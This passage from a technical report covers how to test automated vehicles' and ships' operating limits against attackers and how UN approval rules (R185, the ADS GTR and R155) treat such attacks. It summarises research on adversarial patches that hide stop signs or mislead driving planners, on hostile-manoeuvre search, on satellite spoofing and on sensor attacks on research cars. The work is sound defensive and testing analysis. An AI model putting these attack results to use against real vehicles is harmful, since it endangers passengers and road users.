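2. Include at least one response that works without satellite position, a remote link or outside data.
3. Compare the operator's longest response time with the deadline that remains after the slowest credible detection.
4. Mark places where a road vehicle must not stop. For a ship, mark the last point before each channel where it can still turn back or anchor.
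5. Reserve enough power for the longest likely stop and for moving away afterwards.
6. Give passengers a way to reach a person and leave safely if the normal link fails, and decide what the vehicle does if the danger is outside it.
7. Estimate how cheaply someone could trigger the fallback on purpose, and how long recovery would take.
8. Calculate how many vehicles would stop together if each shared service failed, and test whether an ambulance, fire engine or tug could still get through.
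9. Set the number of waiting vehicles or unanswered requests at which the operator suspends the service.
10. Allow outside information to tighten the limits, and require authentication and an onboard check before it can loosen them.
11. State the evidence needed to resume after each type of attack, who may give the order, and how many vehicles restart first.

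## Testing the claimed limits against an attacker

According to the calculation, the channel limit keeps the ship within 100 m of its planned track. Tests have to show that the radar, alarm and autopilot perform as assumed, even against an attacker who has studied the system.

### Why random tests miss what an attacker finds

Suppose a shuttle's limits allow 10,000 equally likely combinations of conditions, and the shuttle fails in exactly one. The probability that 10,000 independent random test runs all miss that combination is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. Reducing this to 5 percent takes about 30,000 runs. An attacker who knows the combination and can create it will make the shuttle fail every time. Yet even if the tests find the failure, it looks minor, because it would affect only one trip in 10,000 by chance.

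The test team could instead run every combination once, which would find any failure that always occurs under a particular combination. This soon becomes impractical. Ten attributes with five values each give almost 10 million combinations, and an attack with four adjustable settings of ten values each raises the total to about 98 billion.

Dangerous events are rare in recorded traffic, so recordings aren't enough to test the claimed limits. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) discusses this "curse of rarity" and reviews ways to generate rare scenarios. The survey excludes attacks, so a test team can't assume that a scenario generator covers them.

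### What representative sampling supports

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes adding the probability of each combination of conditions to an ODD. Engineers specify how often each attribute value occurs and how attributes depend on each other, and algorithms complete the probability model. The test team then draws its test cases from the model, so common situations appear more often than rare ones.

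His simplest example is a system that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7 percent. Both testers could have calculated that figure by re-weighting their results to match that ratio, and a manufacturer can re-weight the results of old driving tests in the same way.

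The method also gives a stopping rule. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the lower rate that the manufacturer expects. The number of tests n must satisfy:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here α is the accepted risk of rejecting a system that is as good as expected, β is the accepted risk of passing one that fails at rate p₀, and each z is the matching value from the normal distribution. If p₀ is 1 in 1,000, p is half that, and both risks are 5 percent, the team needs about 31,500 tests.

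Wiesbrock writes that if a system misclassifies one case in 10,000, "we may well be satisfied", and that a single counterexample does not show an AI system to be defective. That is reasonable in ordinary operation, where chance selects the cases, but an attacker can select the case that fails, so one repeatable counterexample is enough to refute a claimed limit.

His model can still help with interference that affects a whole region. He shows how to calculate a separate failure rate for part of the ODD. His example is a person detector that meets its target on average but misses people with dark skin twice as often as the target allows. A ship's test team could likewise calculate a separate failure rate for voyages with jamming.

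For targeted attacks, which have no such rate, the team needs methods that look for failures deliberately. Each has its own point at which testing ends:

| Method | Inputs | Stopping rule | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tests from safety goals | Hazards and a library of known threats | Every goal and threat has a test or a written reason for omitting it | Threats missing from the library |
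| Search for hostile manoeuvres | Simulator, formal safety rule, actions open to the attacker | The budget of runs is spent | Failures the search did not reach |
| Sensor-attack tests | An attack, driving software or a vehicle, chosen scenes | Every planned combination has run | Attacks redesigned for this system |
| Penetration testing | The system and an agreed scope | The required depth or the time limit | Weaknesses beyond the team's scope or skill |
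| Robustness guarantee | A model, an image and a type of change | The calculation yields a guaranteed size | Larger changes, and everything after the model |

### From safety goals to attack tests

*SaSeVAL* (Wolschke, Sangchoolie and colleagues, 2021) derives attack tests in four steps: building a library of threats, identifying the safety goals, describing attacks that could violate those goals, and implementing the attacks once the system exists.

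In their main example, an automated car approaches a construction site. A roadside unit announces the site by radio, and the car should warn the driver and hand back control. The team took three functions, including the roadworks warning, and asked what would happen if each failed in ways such as not acting, acting too late or acting intermittently. This produced 29 ratings, 19 of which received an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The ratings led to six safety goals, including one to avoid missing take-over warnings.

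The team then considered each combination of safety goal and attack type, and wrote 23 attack descriptions. One covers an attacker who floods the car's radio unit with messages. It lists the safety goals at stake, the interface, the starting situation and the defence that the tester should expect. Under this description, the attack succeeds if the service shuts down and fails if the car identifies the unwanted sender.

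This makes the test repeatable. But if the service shuts down and the car still returns control to the driver in time, the attack counts as a success without violating the goal on returning control. For an ODD, the tester therefore also has to record what the car did after the attack succeeded.

Finally, the team looks for threats in the library that no description covers, and either adds a description or records why the threat doesn't apply. Wolschke and colleagues consider the result complete, but this check can't find threats missing from the library. The ratings also include exposure, which reflects how often a situation arises. An attacker can wait at a construction site, so a tester who drops attacks because the situation is rare may drop ones that matter. The work stops before implementation, so the 23 descriptions specify tests but don't show whether any car would pass them.

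### Searching for hostile manoeuvres

A library entry such as "hostile driver" does not specify which manoeuvre to test. In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) used a search program to choose the manoeuvre. They placed four cars in one lane in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The attacker drove the first car, and the others used adaptive cruise control to keep a set gap. The attacker aimed to make two of the following cars collide without being involved in the crash.

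They wrote this aim in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "always" and "eventually, within ten seconds". Each run gets a score for how close it came to breaking a rule. If cars must always stay more than 2 m apart, a run whose smallest gap was 9 m scores 7, one whose smallest gap was 2.3 m scores 0.3, and a negative score means a violation. The search uses these scores to choose the next manoeuvre, so it is guided by near misses that random testing would count as passes.

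An earlier version allowed only fixed patterns of braking and acceleration. With more freedom, the search found manoeuvres that the fixed patterns had missed. The result also depended heavily on the search method. Each had 100 runs per configuration:

| Starting condition | Crashes found by Bayesian optimization | Crashes found by the cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Cars at rest | 1,594 | 369 |
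| Cars at steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

Both columns cover the same cars, which looked safer under the weaker search method. A report of "no crashes found" therefore means little without the search method and the number of runs. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues call this kind of search falsification. They distinguish it from verification, which proves that a rule holds for all inputs but is usually impractical for large systems. Falsification can refute a claimed limit with one counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the limit holds.

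The attacks succeeded least often when the cars kept gaps of at least 11 m. A minimum gap of 11 m could become an ODD limit, but a car covers that distance in only about half a second at 72 km/h, the lowest speed tested. The attacker also succeeded at larger gaps when the cars drove faster, so the minimum gap would have to increase with speed. The cars ran simple cruise controllers, and a complete driving system might brake earlier or respond differently.

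Testing complete driving software takes longer. In *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, which the US Department of Transportation helped fund, Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025) connected the open-source driving software Autoware to CARLA but could not make it run faster than real time. At that speed, 10,000 one-minute runs take about a week on one machine. They know of no developers who test for malicious physical interaction, such as cones on the bonnet. They leave tests with real vehicles to future work.

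A formal rule can also be wrong. One of their illustrative rules requires the vehicle to eventually stop before a crossing whenever a pedestrian is on it. The rule has no deadline, so a car could drive through, stop at the same crossing an hour later, and still satisfy it. The test team should try each rule on a few obviously bad runs before giving it to a search program.

### Why a fooled component need not mean a crash

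Most early research on sensor attacks tested a perception model alone. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on AI security in autonomous driving and found that only 25.4 percent of the attacks and defences were tested on the complete driving system. For camera-based object detection, the figure was 7.4 percent. One reason is that a suitable test car cost about $250,000.

Researchers tested three published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector, using a simulated driving system at five speeds, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. All three were highly effective against the detector, but two never made the car run the stop sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph. The car had usually detected the sign before the attack took effect, and its tracking software kept it in memory.

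Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found the same gap and showed how an attacker could close it. They printed altered stop signs, filmed them from a range of distances, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated driving system. The most effective published attack hid the sign in 71 percent of cases overall, but none of the attacks caused a violation at 25 to 35 mph, because the car still detected the sign often enough before it had to brake.

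The researchers then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances where detection affects braking. Against one detector, the success rate for hiding the sign rose only from 41 to 62 percent, but violations at 35 mph rose from none of the ten runs to all ten. That attack was far more dangerous than another with a 71 percent success rate. Across the speeds and detectors, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points.

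The first result could have misled a manufacturer into treating the attacks as harmless. It also came from only ten independent runs, and seeing no failures in ten runs is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. In a further test, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20 percent of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², but in none when it braked at 6 m/s². Passing on a dry road therefore does not show that the car would pass on a slippery one, where braking is weaker.

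Production cars can store a detected sign for even longer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that commercial systems commonly store a sign until the car has passed it. They tried sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models and saw no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, although some functions failed every time.

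This memory helps the car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones. Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90 percent of the time has only a 12 percent chance of hiding it all 20 times. A false sign that fools the detector 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of fooling it at least once over the same 20 chances. A test report that gives only the success rate per image could therefore rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

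The researchers designed their attacks on publicly available models because the cars' software was secret. The 28 negative results show that those attacks did not transfer to the cars, but not what an attacker could do after buying one and practising on it.

### Newer comparisons of complete driving systems

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested printed patterns against three open-source driving systems in the CARLA driving simulator, without changing the systems' code. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three. Patterns designed to steer it off course caused errors in the models, but other parts of the software overrode the wrong commands.

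In two of the systems, a rule compares the planned path with the next satellite-positioned point on the route and steers towards that point if the two differ too much. When the researchers switched off this rule in one system, the same attack took the car out of its lane. In the other system, the attack still failed, probably because the steering controller damped the error.

The result supports a limit on steering attacks only if the satellite position is genuine, because Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not alter it. If the attacker model for an ODD includes satellite spoofing, the test team has to try the printed pattern and a false position together.

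Even tests of complete systems can use a score that hides safety failures. *AD²* (2026) evaluates attacks in closed-loop simulation, where each driving command changes what the car encounters next. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. A car that stops safely halfway scores 50 out of 100, the same as a car that finishes the route but commits infractions that halve its score. Anyone judging a safety limit therefore needs to see route completion and the infraction penalty separately.

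*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed-style patches on newer planners that turn camera images directly into a path. For one planner, the share of cases with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 percent. On the driving log the researchers examined separately, no planned path left the road or went the wrong way, so a test counting only those errors would have recorded no harm. The planner that best resisted patches on that log was still highly vulnerable to digital changes in the image.

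*Beyond Crash* (2026) uses another criterion, under which an attack succeeds if the car follows the attacker's route. The car could obey every traffic rule and still deliver its passenger or cargo to the attacker. If the ODD requires the shuttle to stay on its route, the test has to check for departures from that route as well as collisions.

### Tests on hardware

Simulation leaves out much of what happens in cameras, processors and motors. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran five classes of attack on small research cars that use one camera to follow a road. Each test consisted of five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. The cars logged the type and strength of the attack, the steering output, the processing time and the frame rate.

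Projecting false lane markings onto the road changed the steering but hardly affected the processor. Delaying or dropping camera frames slowed the system but had little effect on the steering. A monitor could use these differences to indicate the likely type of attack.

However, the cars travelled at only 1 to 2 m/s. During a 0.2-second delay, a car at that speed moves 20 to 40 cm, while a car at 50 km/h moves 2.8 m. A delay that looks harmless in the laboratory may therefore be dangerous on a street.

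One of the signatures may also be a product of the test. An attack that repeatedly recalculated its image changes slowed the car because the calculation ran inside the car's control loop. A pattern printed in advance would not cause this slowdown. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who already has access to the car's software, so most of their results apply to limits that include such an attacker.

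### Penetration testing

If an ODD relies on another control to block an attack, testers have to attack that control. Wolschke and colleagues describe four kinds of automotive security test. Functional tests check that a control works as specified. Fuzz tests send many malformed or unexpected messages, and testers can measure how much of the communication protocol they have covered. Penetration testers look for weaknesses and try to exploit them. A red team concentrates on one threat at a time, without a fixed list of methods.

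The draft of ISO/SAE 21434 available in 2021 recommended penetration testing to find weaknesses during development and to validate the finished vehicle. A cybersecurity assurance level determines how thorough the testing must be. A literature survey that Wolschke and colleagues cite found plenty of work on penetration testing for cars but little that started from safety.

The team can connect the test to an ODD by starting from a control specified in its limits. If a ship's limits depend on the operating company blocking a stolen account within two minutes, the testers can use an account set up for the exercise and measure the time from the first false command to the block. They should also record where the ship would have gone in that time.

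A penetration test that finds nothing shows only that one team, with the access and time it had, did not get in. The next software update may add a weakness, and the test does not check whether misleading road signs can fool the vehicle.

### Mathematical guarantees for perception models

A robustness guarantee is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every change to an image up to a given size. Such a proof is closer to what an adversarially aware ODD requires than any number of successful tests, because it covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has thought of.

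One common method runs the model on many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, it is guaranteed for any change smaller than:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ converts the probability to a distance on the normal curve, and R is the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the image's colour values. With colour values from 0 to 1, σ of 0.5 and a probability of 99 percent, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.2.

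The following illustrative figures compare this guarantee with several changes to an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 colour values:

| Change | Size on the same measure |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 1.2 |
| Every value changes by 1 step out of 255 | 1.5 |
| Every value changes by 8 steps, the larger digital limit in *AD²* | 12 |
| A patch covers 1 percent of the image and changes its values by half the scale | 19 |

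The patch is about 17 times larger than the guarantee allows, although it would cover only about 22 by 22 pixels. A misleading sign close to the camera could cover far more.

The method also takes a lot of computing. To establish a probability of 99 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, the model must give the same answer for all of about 690 noisy copies of each image. At 30 images a second, it would have to run more than 20,000 times a second.

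Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that guarantees covered only small digital changes, and that extending them to physical and sensor attacks on vehicles was an open problem. Researchers have also developed guarantees against patches of limited size, mainly for classifying single images. These are closer to what is needed for a sticker on a sign, but an ODD must still relate the size of the patch in the image to the size of the sticker and its distance from the car. A sticker that covers 1 percent of the image at 20 m covers about 4 percent at 10 m.

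Even a strong guarantee covers only the model's answer, so if the model misreads a clean image, the guarantee may protect the wrong answer. It also doesn't cover misleading text on signs. For an ODD, the guarantee is most useful as one step in a larger argument, such as an argument that small changes to the image can't make the detector lose an obstacle before the car has to brake.

### What a test report must record

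A test result supports a stated limit only if the test used the system, attacker and conditions given in that limit. The table shows what a report could record for the ship's channel limit, under which the ship stops using its satellite position when that position differs from the radar fix by more than 30 m for 60 seconds. The values are illustrative.

| Item | Record for the channel limit |
|---|---|
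| Limit and system | POS-07, version 3; versions of the receiver, radar, charts and autopilot software |
| Attacker | One transmitter; knows the thresholds; may adjust the attack after each run; 200 attempts |
| Conditions | Clear water on each side, speed, current, visibility and accuracy of radar fixes |
| Attack delivered | False position second by second, with drifts up to 0.5 m/s and offsets held at 29 m |
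| Comparison | The same passages without an attack, including false alarms |
| Effects | Position error, time to the alarm, rudder orders, greatest distance from the track and how the fallback ended |
| Runs | Every run, including aborted ones, with the reason |
| Simulated parts | Which sensors, water movements and ship responses were simulated, and how they compare with sea trials |

An attacker who can adjust the attack 200 times is stronger than one who gets a single try, so the report should state the number of attempts. It should also state whether the attacker knew about the defences. If the attacker did not know about them, the test may show only that an attack designed for another ship did not work on this one.

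For the same reason, the worst run matters more than the average. The earlier calculation allows the ship to go up to 95 m off its track, within 100 m of clear water. If it goes 97 m off in one run, it is still in clear water, but one of the assumptions in the calculation is wrong. The manufacturer has to find out which before relying on the remaining 3 m.

Some runs should go beyond the limit, for example with a drift of 1 m/s or with the radar unavailable. They show whether the second threshold and the missing-data rule work, and how quickly safety is lost once the attacker exceeds the assumptions. The team should keep these runs separate from those inside the limit, since a failure beyond the limit has a different meaning.

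Simulation results need evidence that the simulator is accurate for the attack being tested. Shen and colleagues compared stop-sign detection in 20 physical drives with the same scene in simulation and found an average correlation of 0.75. This supports simulating that sign attack, but it does not validate the simulator for laser light or satellite signals. The report should include the raw logs and settings so that an approving authority can repeat selected runs.

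## What approval rules for road vehicles require

In Europe, Japan and many other markets, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval to sell a type of vehicle. A self-driving vehicle generally needs one approval for its automated driving system (ADS), which covers the ODD, and another for cybersecurity, which covers most of the analysis of attacks. A limit such as "stop when the satellite position and the other sensors disagree by more than a set distance" concerns both approvals.

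### The new UN rules and their status

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS) with the same technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) is for parties to a 1958 agreement, such as the EU members, Japan and South Korea, which approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the GTR is a non-binding template, and each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law.

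R185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object, R185 will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. At the time of the vote, UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. WP.29 also amended about ninety older vehicle regulations so that they work for vehicles without a driver's controls, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

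The official guidance will come later still. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that WP.29 was due to discuss a draft in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. Authorities may therefore have only a draft to help them interpret R185 during the first weeks they apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that the guidance adds explanations and examples but no new obligations. It therefore could not require an adversarially-aware ODD.

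Amendments could change these rules. A UN working group starts on a second phase of the rules in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its topics include the description of the operational design domain, remote assistance, connectivity and driving systems built from a single AI model.

R185 applies to cars, buses, goods vehicles and quadricycles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer therefore has to persuade an assessor, with its own argument, that its vehicle is safe, and should not expect a prescribed spoofing test.

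### Declaring the ODD

The UN definition of the ODD, quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, covers the conditions under which an ADS feature is designed to operate. Each feature has its own ODD, so a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature needs two. The definition neither includes nor excludes conditions that an attacker creates.

The manufacturer must describe these conditions, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The safety case must also show how they depend on each other. In April 2026, engineers at the University of Warwick proposed that the guidance refer to dependencies between attributes "and their respective values", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). A lower speed limit in rain is one such dependency. Another is the limit in the earlier braking example,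 where the safe speed depended on the sight distance and on how long an attack could hide an obstacle. A manufacturer could therefore write an attack limit into the existing format.

GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the regulation, the draft guidance and the proposed changes to both mention no duty to do so. The summaries may omit clauses, so an applicant should check the adopted text, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137, before concluding that no such duty exists.

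The rules mention cybersecurity in general terms. According to Inside Global Tech's account of the drafts, an ADS must include cybersecurity and software-update capabilities. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security testing, describes cybersecurity in the GTR as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with the existing UN cybersecurity regulation. These duties help keep attackers out, but they do not settle what the shuttle does when someone attacks it with a transmitter, without breaking in.

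The drafts also require safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as disabling the manual controls while the ADS is driving. That example concerns misuse by someone inside the vehicle. Putting a traffic cone on the bonnet is different, because the stranger who does it isn't using the vehicle.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, saw no need for the GTR to require more detail than ISO 34503. It argued that manufacturers already have a reason to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD gives them more conditions to validate. This is true of rain, but the incentive is reversed for attacks, because a manufacturer that writes "no attacker present" into its ODD has less to validate.

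The Alliance also asked for a way to make small changes to an approved ODD without full recertification. For example, a threshold for disagreement between position sources may need to change within weeks of a new attack being published, and a slow procedure would leave the old threshold in use. The procedure could be quicker for changes that only tighten a limit, since widening one needs new evidence.

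### The safety management system and the safety case

A safety management system (SMS) is the set of procedures a company uses to find, assess and reduce risks, from development until the last vehicle leaves service. The company must also pass safety requirements on to its suppliers. Authorities audit the SMS, but according to the Alliance, the January 2026 draft of the GTR did not specify how often they must do so or what qualifications auditors need. An auditor interested in attacks could ask the company to show how its safety team learned of the last published attack on a sensor similar to its own, and what the team did about it.

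The safety case then applies to the particular ADS. It describes the system and its safety concept, and supports its claims with arguments and evidence. The main claim is that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The Alliance objected that nobody can yet measure that standard.

For some attacks, an ADS can be compared with a careful human driver without any measurement. A careful driver ignores a billboard reading "TURN RIGHT" and keeps following the road when satellite navigation shows the car in a field. If either input sends an ADS the wrong way, the ADS has done worse than the human driver. The comparison is less useful for attacks that affect both, such as a laser that dazzles the camera and the driver.

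The manufacturer also has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the authority audits the manufacturer's scenario analysis. An annex to R185 lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A title in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* indicates that the drafting group worked on a method for deriving scenarios and the necessary driving skills from the ODD. A manufacturer could use the same method for hostile behaviour by including a driver who boxes in the shuttle among the road users expected on its route.

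People can disagree about whether an attack is reasonably foreseeable, and the Alliance complained that the draft did not explain how to quantify foreseeability. After the protests in San Francisco, no robotaxi company could plausibly call coning unforeseeable. Misleading roadside text is harder to classify, because researchers have demonstrated the attack on models and a small robot, but nobody has documented an attacker using it on a public road. A manufacturer that leaves it out should record why, so an assessor can challenge the reason.

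The draft GTR also called for an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wanted to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation. For an attack limit, the reviewer's skills matter as much as their employer. A safety engineer may accept an assumption that a security engineer would question, such as "cannot alter radar" in an attacker model.

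### Confirmatory tests and fallback

The authority can run confirmatory tests to check claims in the safety case. Under the draft GTR, each country could choose whether to run these tests, and the scenarios were not precisely defined. The Alliance saw this as a source of uncertainty for manufacturers. This flexibility also lets an authority test an attack that the manufacturer did not choose, or repeat the worst run from the manufacturer's report.

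In September 2026, the UK listed requirements in R185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It asked whether to align, simplify, consolidate or remove the whole assessment section. Until that is decided, a manufacturer could document compliance with a requirement that assessors have no instructions for checking.

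When a feature leaves its ODD, it must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place and obey traffic rules while doing so. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains that this applies whether or not the feature can ask a human to take over. R185 calls the end state a mitigated risk condition. A Canadian proposal from September 2026 gives the vehicle's lane, the shoulder and a parking space as examples of where it may stop.

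The duty starts when the vehicle leaves its ODD, so an attack triggers it only if the attack breaches a stated limit and the monitor detects the breach.

The manufacturer must also run "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. The European Commission proposed guidance that encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they chose and how many, and dropped a reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the change). For attacks, the reasons for the choice are more informative than the number, because even a thousand fallback tests with a working data link don't show how the vehicle responds when the link is jammed.

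The rules do not yet cover the loss of remote support. A UK paper from October 2026 suggests that the second phase might add requirements for how an ADS performs when it does not get expected remote support. Given the stoppage in Wuhan, a manufacturer whose vehicles depend on remote support should address the loss of that support in the safety case without waiting for such a requirement.

### What the manufacturer must report

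After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authority and use the findings to update its hazard analysis. The draft guidance refers most directly to attacks in its list of reportable cybersecurity issues, which included a compromised electronic control unit (ECU) relevant to safety and manipulation of the ADS control channel.

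According to GlobalAutoRegs, a proposal for the July 2026 meeting would change the first entry to any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant ECU and delete the second. Manufacturers would then have to report threats before anyone exploited them. The second entry is the better fit for a thief who sends commands from an operator's stolen account, because this manipulates the control channel without necessarily compromising an ECU. Neither entry covers a doctored road sign.

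Manufacturers must also report performance problems that present an unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE International proposed in spring 2026 that a problem should count only if its frequency and severity amount to an unreasonable risk "within the declared ODD". Frequency is a poor guide to attacks in reporting, as it is in testing. That wording might also let a manufacturer that wrote "no attacker present" into its ODD leave a spoofed vehicle's behaviour out of these reports.

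Events with serious consequences have their own thresholds. In the January draft of the GTR, these included injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. An attack that strands a hundred cars for an hour might not reach either threshold if nobody is hurt and no car needs towing.

The draft guidance covers vehicles that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition. The revised text from July concerns an automated driving system that does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case defines. Under that text, a car that stops in the middle lane of a ring road, as some did in Wuhan, has not failed if its safety case allows the stop. The drafting group removed provisions about the choice of stopping place, but agreed to revisit cases where the stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved on.

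Investigators need records that let them tell an attack from a fault. R185 requires a data storage system for automated driving, but the UK was still comparing ways to record what happens after a feature without a fallback user leaves its ODD. For spoofing, the most useful records would be both the satellite position and the independent position, from before the alarm until the vehicle stopped. If the system stored only the final position estimate, investigators might be unable to separate the false track from the true one.

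### UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity

The attack analysis comes under an older rule, UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), which has two stages. The authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which covers risk assessment, protection, monitoring and response to attacks during development, production and the years afterwards. The resulting certificate lasts three years, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The authority then assesses each vehicle type through document checks and tests. The manufacturer has to identify the vehicle's critical elements, assess the risks to them and show that its protective measures work.

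R155 doesn't prescribe a risk assessment method. Many companies use the ISO/SAE 21434 procedure, which produced the altered road sign's feasibility rating earlier in this report. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, also points to that standard in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* for dividing security duties between carmakers and suppliers.

Annex 5 of R155 lists threats that the manufacturer has to consider and measures against them. The threats include attacks on the manufacturer's servers, on communication channels, on software updates and on stored data. Two that are especially relevant to an ODD are the spoofing of messages and the manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex's examples are spoofed satellite navigation messages and a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

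Manufacturers therefore cannot obtain R155 approval without considering satellite spoofing. To counter spoofed messages, the annex calls for the vehicle to verify that the messages it receives are authentic and intact. This suits remote commands, which can carry a digital signature, but is harder to apply to satellite position because of the limits of signal authentication described earlier.

A manufacturer could instead record that the shuttle checks its satellite position against other sensors, and treat the risk as reduced. The risk assessment would then be complete without stating how far off its route the shuttle may be before the check makes it stop, a distance the ODD needs to include.

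An altered road sign is not among the threats listed in R155's annex. R155 defines a threat broadly, as a "potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organization or a person (official text on EUR-Lex). But the regulation protects vehicles against cyber threats to their electrical and electronic components, and a camera that photographs a false sign is working normally. The manufacturer must also consider relevant risks outside the annex, so an authority can ask about the sign. The manufacturer could reply that the sign belongs in the safety case.

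### Where a limit can fall between the two approvals

The ADS approval starts from the conditions in which the vehicle drives, while R155 starts from the parts that someone might attack. Operating limits that account for attack have to be based on both. The table shows how the two approvals cover four attacks and, for each attack, gives a question that the assessors for one approval could leave to those for the other.

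| Attack | What the ADS approval covers | What R155 covers | Question that may go unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite position | Stopping after an ODD exit | The spoofing risk and the measures against it | Does the alarm come early enough to keep the vehicle on its route? |
| Altered road sign | Reasonably foreseeable situations | Threats to electronic components | Which team has to test the sign? |
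| Stolen operator account | Features that accept remote commands | The manufacturer and its suppliers | How quickly can the operating company block the account? |
| Jammed link to remote support | Stopping after an ODD exit | Attacks that block communication | How many vehicles would stop at once, and where? |

The UK described the third gap in April 2026. The ADS rules allow a company that operates vehicles to end automated driving remotely. R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but an operating company is a customer. An attacker who got into the operating company's systems could send an automated vehicle unauthorised requests that the manufacturer never had to analyse, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026). The UK proposed that manufacturers should identify these risks and tell operators the minimum security controls their workstations need. It also drafted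 additions to the threats and countermeasures in Annex 5.

In UK terminology, a remote termination disables the ADS features until someone rescinds it. An attacker could use one stolen account to stop many vehicles and keep them stopped. If the manufacturer's security file ends at the workstation, the safety case has to cover the login controls and the procedure for restoring the vehicles.

One authority may also certify a manufacturer's cybersecurity management system while another approves the vehicle. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed in May 2026 that the same authority should do both, so that it can assess the system and the vehicle as a whole. A similar requirement was later under discussion for the management systems of ADS manufacturers. Industry associations objected in September that companies using several authorities would need to have the same system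 approved two or three times. They proposed letting authorities agree to use each other's certificates. That would save work, but an authority that accepts another's certificate may never see the reasoning behind a control that the ODD depends on.

Approving the ADS separately from the vehicle could create another gap. In October, the UK and its approval authority considered letting a supplier obtain approval for an ADS that several carmakers then install. The difficulties they listed included suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility. A carmaker that can't see the supplier's attacker model can't tell whether its own antenna or choice of radar breaks one of that model's assumptions.

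A short requirement could link the two analyses. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane-keeping, the assessor confirms that the safety approach accounts for cyber-attacks that affect the vehicle's safety, and the manufacturer may use its R155 analysis for this. That link is still general, because it doesn't require a threshold for each attack.

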